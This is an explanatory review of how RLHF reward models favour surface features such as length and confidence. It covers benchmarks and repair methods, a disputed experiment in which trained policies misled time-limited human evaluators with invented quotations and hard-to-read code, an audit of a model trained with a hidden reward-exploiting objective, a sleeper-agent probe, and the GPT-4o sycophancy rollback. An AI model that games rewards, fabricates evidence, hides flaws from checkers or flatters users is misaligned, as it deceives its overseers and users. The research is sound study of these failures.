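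In their second experiment, the researchers gave the language models an instruction about style. In one version, they told the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and in another, to respond authoritatively and persuasively. Raters saw the user's request and two answers but not the instruction. Those checking for errors were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

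An instruction about tone might change how many errors the answers really contain, so the authors carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

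The raters judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the three groups, but Hosking and colleagues found the most errors in them. Their figures are rough, because they spread 300 answers over five instructions (two of which varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 answers each. That is too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But the gap between 2% and 25% is much too wide to be chance. Hosking and colleagues also note that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

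Adding more raters would not fix this error, because raters share it. Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may just sound more assertive. The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is only preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, but the models differed in other ways too.

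### How a slight preference for length took over

Length was the first surface feature that researchers studied in depth. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons of long answers to questions, RLHF raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). To measure how much of the rise in reward was due to length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared answers only within each band. Just 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% and 53% on the other two datasets.

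Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges standing in for people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Any preference the judges may have had for length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

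In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with their length. The model learned to reward length easily, but not the other reasons for people's choices. Researchers who tracked individual comparisons through training found that the model still had low confidence on most of them. The comparisons it became confident about mostly fitted the rule that longer is better, and its confident mistakes were mostly cases where people preferred the shorter answer.

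### Newer reward models have different biases

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in 2025. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data, by adding one of five features to an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or flattery. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time.

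By contrast, the reward models and people both strongly favoured lists, and disagreement was only about 15%. A strong preference for a surface feature therefore doesn't prove that a reward model's preferences differ from its evaluators'. But a preference they share can still be a bad one, as the experiment with assertive answers showed.

Developers have since worked on reducing the bias towards length in particular, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using short and wordy versions of correct answers. An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the wordy versions. Several newer ones penalised wordiness, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. AI models used as judges also vary. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five favoured padded answers, a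 Claude model preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference.

The preference for confidence has proved harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at preferring them to wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, although the hedged version misleads the user less. Training on such scores rewards a policy for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

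### Benchmarks that set style against substance

A reward model that relies on style can still score well on a test if the better answers also have the style it prefers. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the *RM-Bench* benchmark to prevent this. For most topics, the same language model wrote both the right and the wrong answer, and each came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

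In October 2024 the best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of comparisons where style favoured that answer, 74.7% where the styles matched, and 46.6% where style favoured the wrong answer. Guessing would give 50%. In mathematics, its accuracy fell to 28.4% when style favoured the wrong answer, so style outweighed correctness in most of those comparisons.

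A reward model can penalize a factual error very little. In one example, another reward model gave a score of 4.48 to an answer that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Incorrectly changing "superposition" to "entanglement" lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead of 0.18 means it should win about 54% of comparisons with the correct answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimal training would multiply its odds relative to the correct answer by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6.

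*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test, built mostly from new questions written by people. In all but one category, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the paper's results table with 84.1%. It scored 84.6% on factual accuracy but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. It was still top of the leaderboard when Fein and colleagues tested it and four other reward models in 2026 and found that all five penalised hedging.

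RewardBench 2 can only test for errors that a person or model has caught. To label answers as accurate or inaccurate, Malik and colleagues asked two language models and kept the label when both agreed, with spot checks by hand. An answer containing an error that both models missed would therefore usually be labeled accurate. Researchers also still use the older RM-Bench. *BiasReducer* (2026), a bias-repair method from September, is evaluated on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and on a newer set covering seven superficial biases, including assertiveness.

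### Why a good test score does not predict good training

Benchmarks like these use a fixed set of answers, while training keeps moving the policy towards answers with higher scores. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers contain a quirk that the reward model greatly overrates. In a random pair, there is about a 2% chance that exactly one answer has the quirk, so the flaw can lower accuracy by at most about two points. But if a developer draws 100 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the quirk and is chosen.

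Accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it affects training exactly as halving $\beta$ would. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore produce very different policies.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that testers cannot determine from a fixed test set whether repairing a reward model will help or do harm in training, even if they know the true reward of every answer in the set. The proof describes four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, and therefore the same test results, but different starting policies. In two cases the repair makes the trained policy better, though in one of them it also shifts another bias. In the other two, it makes the policy worse. The outcome depends on which answers the starting policy tends to give, and the test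 set contains no information about that.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found a positive correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, but they compared only a few reward models, and the result was not statistically significant. Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so picking the top scorer on their own benchmark does not ensure a good policy.

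### What the repairs achieved

The most direct way to correct length bias is to balance the training data so that longer answers don't win more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three of their datasets. It worked well on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, apparently because it had learned little apart from length. On the third dataset, the correlation hardly changed.

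Another approach is to score style and quality separately. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives an answer one score for correctness and another for verbosity. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the RM-Bench answers. The correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones in the safety category, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the correctness scores of good and bad answers overlapped heavily. Scoring verbosity separately doesn't help if the reward model can't detect the error.

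Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to the training data. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept the original winner, which gave the reward model many examples of answers with the feature losing. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. Overall benchmark scores changed little. Disagreement rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the extra pairs made them favour the features less than people did.

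Developers can also combine several reward models into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. This helps when the models make different mistakes, because one model's quirk is then harder to exploit. But if all the models learned from raters who trust confident answers, averaging keeps the bias. In a review of earlier work, Oprea and Bâra conclude that ensembles make reward models more robust but leave some exploitable blind spots. Fein and colleagues add that an ensemble can't pick out and remove one feature.

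### Removing a feature from inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues' own method does remove particular features, by editing the reward model's internal calculations. Before it produces a score, a reward model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers averaged these lists over wordy answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for wordiness. They then subtracted the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

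$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The reward model computes its score from what is left. In the older DeBERTa model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers also had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, which is closer to how a policy exploits a score. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right.

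*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make a preference fragile. In one example, a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776, over July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. The preference flipped after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be misleading and a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Altered answers activated a distinctive set of these features, and suppressing those features substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences.

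Both methods need examples, which researchers cannot prepare for a bias they have not thought of. Fein and colleagues had to write wordy and concise versions of the same answers, and the sparse autoencoder method needs pairs of original and altered answers to show which features react.

### When one bias gives way to another

Correcting one surface feature can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. But the share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left both roughly unchanged. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a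 developer who looked only at that test and at length would have thought the penalty had worked.

Penalising length probably makes answers more confident because hedges take up space and the reward model already favours confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They surveyed 30 published papers on repairing such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule it out. Twelve showed better results after optimisation but did not track whether other biases had grown. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the repaired reward model, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy. This test rules out substitution only among the features measured.

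That limit is serious for subtle deception. A program can count exclamation marks, and a language model can add jargon on request, but making a counterfactual pair for a misleading claim requires knowing that the claim is misleading, and the original evaluators missed this.

### Can auditors find a bias that nobody has named?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, most of them invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on documents describing these biases, then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited the biases left out of that second stage. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly.

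Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour without knowing about this hidden objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams, which had access to the model's internals and training data, found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and probing conversations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

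The result is an encouraging sign of what auditors can do with full access, but planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. The training data contained documents describing the biases, which auditors could find by searching. A bias that a reward model learns from thousands of slightly skewed choices has no such document. Chocolate in a savoury recipe is also obviously odd, whereas length and confidence often accompany good answers. The teams also knew that the exercise contained something to find. By contrast, before Singhal and colleagues studied length, several research groups had noticed that RLHF made answers longer and had largely dismissed it as a side effect of the training algorithm.

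## Do models learn to mislead human evaluators? A 2024 experiment and its disputed replication

A reward model can favour confident, polished answers without making the policy any better at fooling people. The policy might only exploit a quirk that every human reader would notice, as OpenAI's early summariser did. To test whether training makes a policy better at fooling people, researchers have to show evaluators its outputs from before and after training and count how often the evaluators accept wrong answers.

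Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models learn to mislead human evaluators, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They reported that people accepted wrong outputs far more often after RLHF, although the models had hardly improved at their tasks. A second team later reviewed the code and found problems that change what the result means.

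### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward, $R^*$, is whether an output is correct in this experiment. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the proxy that the policy learns from. If the proxy and the human evaluators share a weakness, $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$ can both rise while correctness stays the same.

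To measure this, Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers. For reading they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Several readers without a time limit had settled the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test.

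The starting policies were two small language models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, which the team first fine-tuned on examples of each task. They then ran reinforcement learning in three set-ups:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** The reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier experiment on the same passages.
- **Reading, general reward.** The reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two chatbots and pick the better reply.
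- **Programming.** There were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the team imitated one. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This score matched human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (0.63).

### How people judged the outputs

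For the reading task, the team hired 35 people through the freelance platform Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. These numbers exclude people the team dropped after a trial round because they were careless, cheated or agreed with everything.

Readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The average passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so they could only search or skim it. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after training.

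The most important measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept:

$$P\big(R^{\text{human}} = 1 \mid R^* = 0\big)$$

Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, training might have changed the rate just by changing which questions the policy got wrong. Each rate is based on roughly 100 questions, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points.

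| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

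Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading set-ups and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

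On the reading task, both versions of the policy invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. One question was about the effects of redirecting money towards open-access journals. The starting policy argued for the wrong answer in general terms, while the trained policy supported the same answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator approved the trained policy's answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

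The trained policy also argued more consistently. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which revealed that its argument was flawed. After training, the arguments stuck to one option, and their reasoning errors were harder to spot. Readers who accepted a wrong answer were more often completely confident in it than before training.

The trained policy's faulty programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and relied on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all of these tests, whereas wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for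 the starting policy's program. The trained policy had also learned to avoid mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The policy was trained on two easy tests per problem, without these evaluators or their tests. What it learned also misled people who check programs in a similar way.

### The control run

If the flawed reward caused the problem, a policy trained on correctness should mislead people less. Wen and colleagues tested this by rewarding the policy only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. When people judged programs, their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure", because the reward had not improved the arguments.

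Training on correctness can still make outputs harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy went up, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling valid solutions from invalid ones.

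Evaluators may make more errors because a policy has learned to persuade them or because its work has become harder to follow, so a higher error rate alone doesn't show persuasion. The direction of the errors in Wen and colleagues' results is stronger evidence, because evaluators increasingly accepted wrong answers rather than making more mistakes of every kind.

### Intended and unintended deception

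Earlier researchers had usually produced misleading models on purpose, by prompting a model to deceive people, fine-tuning it on bad behaviour, or giving it a reward designed to be easy to cheat. Wen and colleagues call the results intended sophistry. They call their own result unintended sophistry because they gave no instruction to mislead and used what they describe as "a standard RLHF pipeline".

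The distinction matters for testing safeguards because researchers often test their detectors on models they have built to be deceptive, which is much easier than waiting for a deceptive model to appear. One such model is the sleeper agent, which Anthropic trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic researchers had detected its flawed programs almost perfectly (a ROC-AUC of 0.993) with a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity.

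To build the probe, they recorded the model's activity on two short texts in which an assistant was asked if it was a helpful AI, answering yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two recordings gave a direction to look for when the model wrote code. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method by adding a small neural network and tuning its settings. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance.

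The probe likely worked on the sleeper agent because a trigger switches that model from normal code to flawed code, which leaves a clear internal trace. A model that has only learned which programs earn a reward may have no such switch, and may not represent internally that a given program is wrong. The probe's failure on the RLHF-trained model therefore suggests that models deliberately trained to deceive are a poor test of detectors, but it doesn't show that the RLHF-trained model was hiding anything.

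### The missing story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) challenged the claim that this was a standard pipeline. The three researchers had wanted to build on the experiment and started by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. They reproduced the automatic part of the result, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

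But in repeated runs, the trained policy gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting policy already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen and colleagues had not known.

Chandna and colleagues traced this to the text the two models received during training. The code cut each passage to about 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages. In 86 to 89% of cases, it judged that the shortened passage lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the policy could only guess on most questions.

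The reward model received even less information. Its input included the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage, so it could not check whether a quotation was real. A right answer and a wrong answer with equally good arguments would get about the same score, which left the policy with almost no way to raise its reward except by arguing better.

Wen and colleagues' main text doesn't mention this. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

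The problem was milder in the programming runs, where the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the policy's answers to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming.

### What happened with the full text

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process passages this long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B. They also prompted the policy to reason before answering and gave the reward model clearer instructions for judging the argument.

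With these changes, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When the reward model could check the passage and the policy could read it, giving correct answers became the better way to earn reward.

That run changed several things at once, so the team ran another with the new model and prompts but again without the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the policy needed the text to improve. But the pattern they had set out to explain, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return.

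This result doesn't fit their summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If missing text were enough to cause the reward hacking, it should have returned when they removed the text. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they did not test the two separately. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or with modestly more realistic prompts.

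The replicators also defined reward hacking more narrowly than the original claim did, counting it only when accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness hardly moved. A policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still win more approval by arguing more persuasively, but testing that would have required showing the new arguments to people.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain the policy with the task-specific reward model, or retrain it on the programming task. They did, however, find the same missing passage in the code for the task-specific reward. One run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, and they had a small academic budget.

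### The authors' reply

In a section of the critique's LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argue that people with limited time can't check a long document for every answer they judge, and that a reward model that isn't given the document imitates this. They add that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

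They deny that the deception was in effect intended, saying they neither asked for it nor rewarded it directly. A reward that can be cheated doesn't make the cheating intentional, they argue, because every reward learned from human preferences can be cheated to some degree. They concede that "intentionality is a spectrum" and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

The two sides use "unintended" differently. Wen and colleagues mean that nobody wanted the policy to mislead people, and the critique does not contradict that. Chandna and colleagues mean that the behaviour should arise from a set-up that a competent developer might use. By that standard, a reading task in which neither the policy nor the reward model has the text is a poor example, because they consider the missing text a serious bug that developers would try to fix.

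The comparison with hurried human judges is only partly convincing. The reply cites earlier experiments in which judges also lacked the passage, but Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who had three minutes and the passage, judged 57 to 59% of the starting policy's answers correctly. That is not much better than guessing, but it shows a real preference for correct answers, which a reward model trained on many such judgments could learn if it also had the passage. Without the passage, the reward model loses most of this weak signal.

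### What survives

Chandna and colleagues did not find a fault in the human study itself. People with limited time, including careful evaluators with a financial incentive to be right, accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can become more convincing without becoming more correct when its reward can't detect factual errors. In Lang and colleagues' model of partial observation, this is deceptive inflation, though the evaluators here were real people rather than simulated.

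The programming result is more reliable than the reading result. The policy saw most problem descriptions in full, and the critics doubt that the cuts to the others explain most of the effect. But the reward came from two easy tests that the researchers chose to imitate human judgments, not from a reward model trained on those judgments. The result shows what can happen when developers reward a model for passing shallow checks and then rely on people who make similar checks.

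The experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models mislead people when the reward model has the relevant text and the policy can find the right answer. For the reading task, the repaired run suggests that RLHF doesn't do this. The size of the original effect is also not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because both flaws pushed the policy towards persuasion.

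In the repaired run, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody knows whether people would find them more convincing than the starting policy's mistakes. With the general reward, about 48% of the original starting policy's answers were wrong and people accepted 46.7% of those, so accepted errors made up roughly 22% of all answers. After training, that share was around 35%. In the repaired run it can't exceed 28%, and it would exceed 22% only if people accepted more than 80% of the wrong answers. Users might therefore end up with fewer false beliefs overall, even if each remaining mistake is more persuasive.

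Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which researchers train on ordinary human comparisons, give both models the full text, and then ask people to judge, under a time limit, the wrong answers produced before and after training.

### Newer experiments that fill part of the gap

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied a judge that had all the information it needed but lacked skill. The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model rewarded solutions it thought were correct. The judge saw the whole problem and written solution. It solved about two thirds of such problems when tested itself, and the model being trained soon did better.

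Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept climbing. The judge also became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. This kind of reward hacking can therefore happen even when no text is missing. However, the judge was an AI model, and the policy may have found weaknesses that people don't share.

Kirchner and colleagues found some evidence that such weaknesses can carry over to people. They trained a "sneaky" version of their model to write wrong solutions that a much smaller AI model would accept. Over successive rounds, its errors became subtler, and contractors also found them harder to catch. The researchers intended this deception, since they rewarded the model for being wrong. They also warn that the human part of the experiment was a pilot study with design flaws.

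The critique of the reading task also raises doubt about whether the policy was hiding answers it knew. If it mostly couldn't know them, it was bluffing. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both situations with a shopping assistant trained on users' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

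The trained assistant therefore often contradicted information it had been given. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had not confused it about the products nearly as much as its claims implied. This addresses the doubt about the policy but not the one about the evaluator, because customers in this simulated market could see only the price. An AI model also sorted the assistant's statements into true and false, so the study doesn't measure how many people believed them.

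### Does training on human reactions make models more persuasive?

Two other studies tested trained models on real people, though they measured changes in opinion rather than factual mistakes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with language models. The researchers trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one.

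With openly available Llama models, this made the conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The reward model was trained only to score persuasiveness, so its scores did not account for accuracy. The researchers found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. The selected replies contained more factual claims, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive.

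This is the clearest human evidence that selecting replies for people's reactions can make the replies less accurate. However, the loss of accuracy was small, and persuasion was the openly stated goal. Picking the best of a dozen replies is also much weaker optimization than a long run of reinforcement learning.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no such gain. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate persuasive arguments, then used a relative of DPO to train it on pairs in which one argument had changed readers' minds more than the other. Among 835 participants who read texts on ten political issues, imitation made the model more persuasive than an earlier version trained on conspiracy texts, but the preference stage added almost nothing (0.03 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues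 had found the reverse, with a clear gain from the reward model and none from imitation. The teams used different methods and data, so the conflict may come from how hard each one optimised, or from how informative its preference data was about what persuades people.

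## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. The update had been trained on users' reactions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days because it had unintentionally made the chatbot too eager to please. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

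### The release and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

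### How a new reward could tip the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once. They cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The total is roughly a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

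OpenAI had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked beneficial. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can do harm when combined. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.5 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2. Any single change leaves the honest answer 0.3 ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.1 ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier worked example, optimal training on the original reward multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 148. After one change it multiplies them by about 20, but after all three it divides them by about 2.7.

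OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not quantify it. It did not publish the weights, the contribution of each change, or how much more often the updated model flattered people. It also did not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would be the most direct test of the explanation.

It is unclear how new the thumbs feedback signal was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes this feedback as an ordinary part of shaping its models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the data this way before, since it had been collecting it for years. OpenAI's explanation is a plausible diagnosis but not a measured result, and only OpenAI has the data to check it.

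### Why the checks missed it

The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions before release, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk, though, and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

Expert testers also talked to the model at length. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did find the model too sycophantic and that management released it anyway.

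Management had favourable results from an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that four employees told the New York Times that users preferred this version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to launch the update on the basis of such signals.

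The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because both relied on users' approval. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies, and usage. Return visits differ somewhat from ratings, but they also reflect whether people like the product, and people may return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice.

Users may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Most did not notice the difference, and they gave both chatbots equally high ratings for helpfulness and reliability. An A/B test based on those ratings would not have favored either chatbot.

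The public noticed the April update, probably because its flattery was so blatant. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Praise that earns a thumbs-up once may become irritating by the twentieth reply, but a rating of a single reply can't reflect this change.

### How often evaluators choose the agreeable answer

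Anthropic researchers had investigated the problem two years earlier in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 comparisons from the HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. The effect was modest, since no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses.

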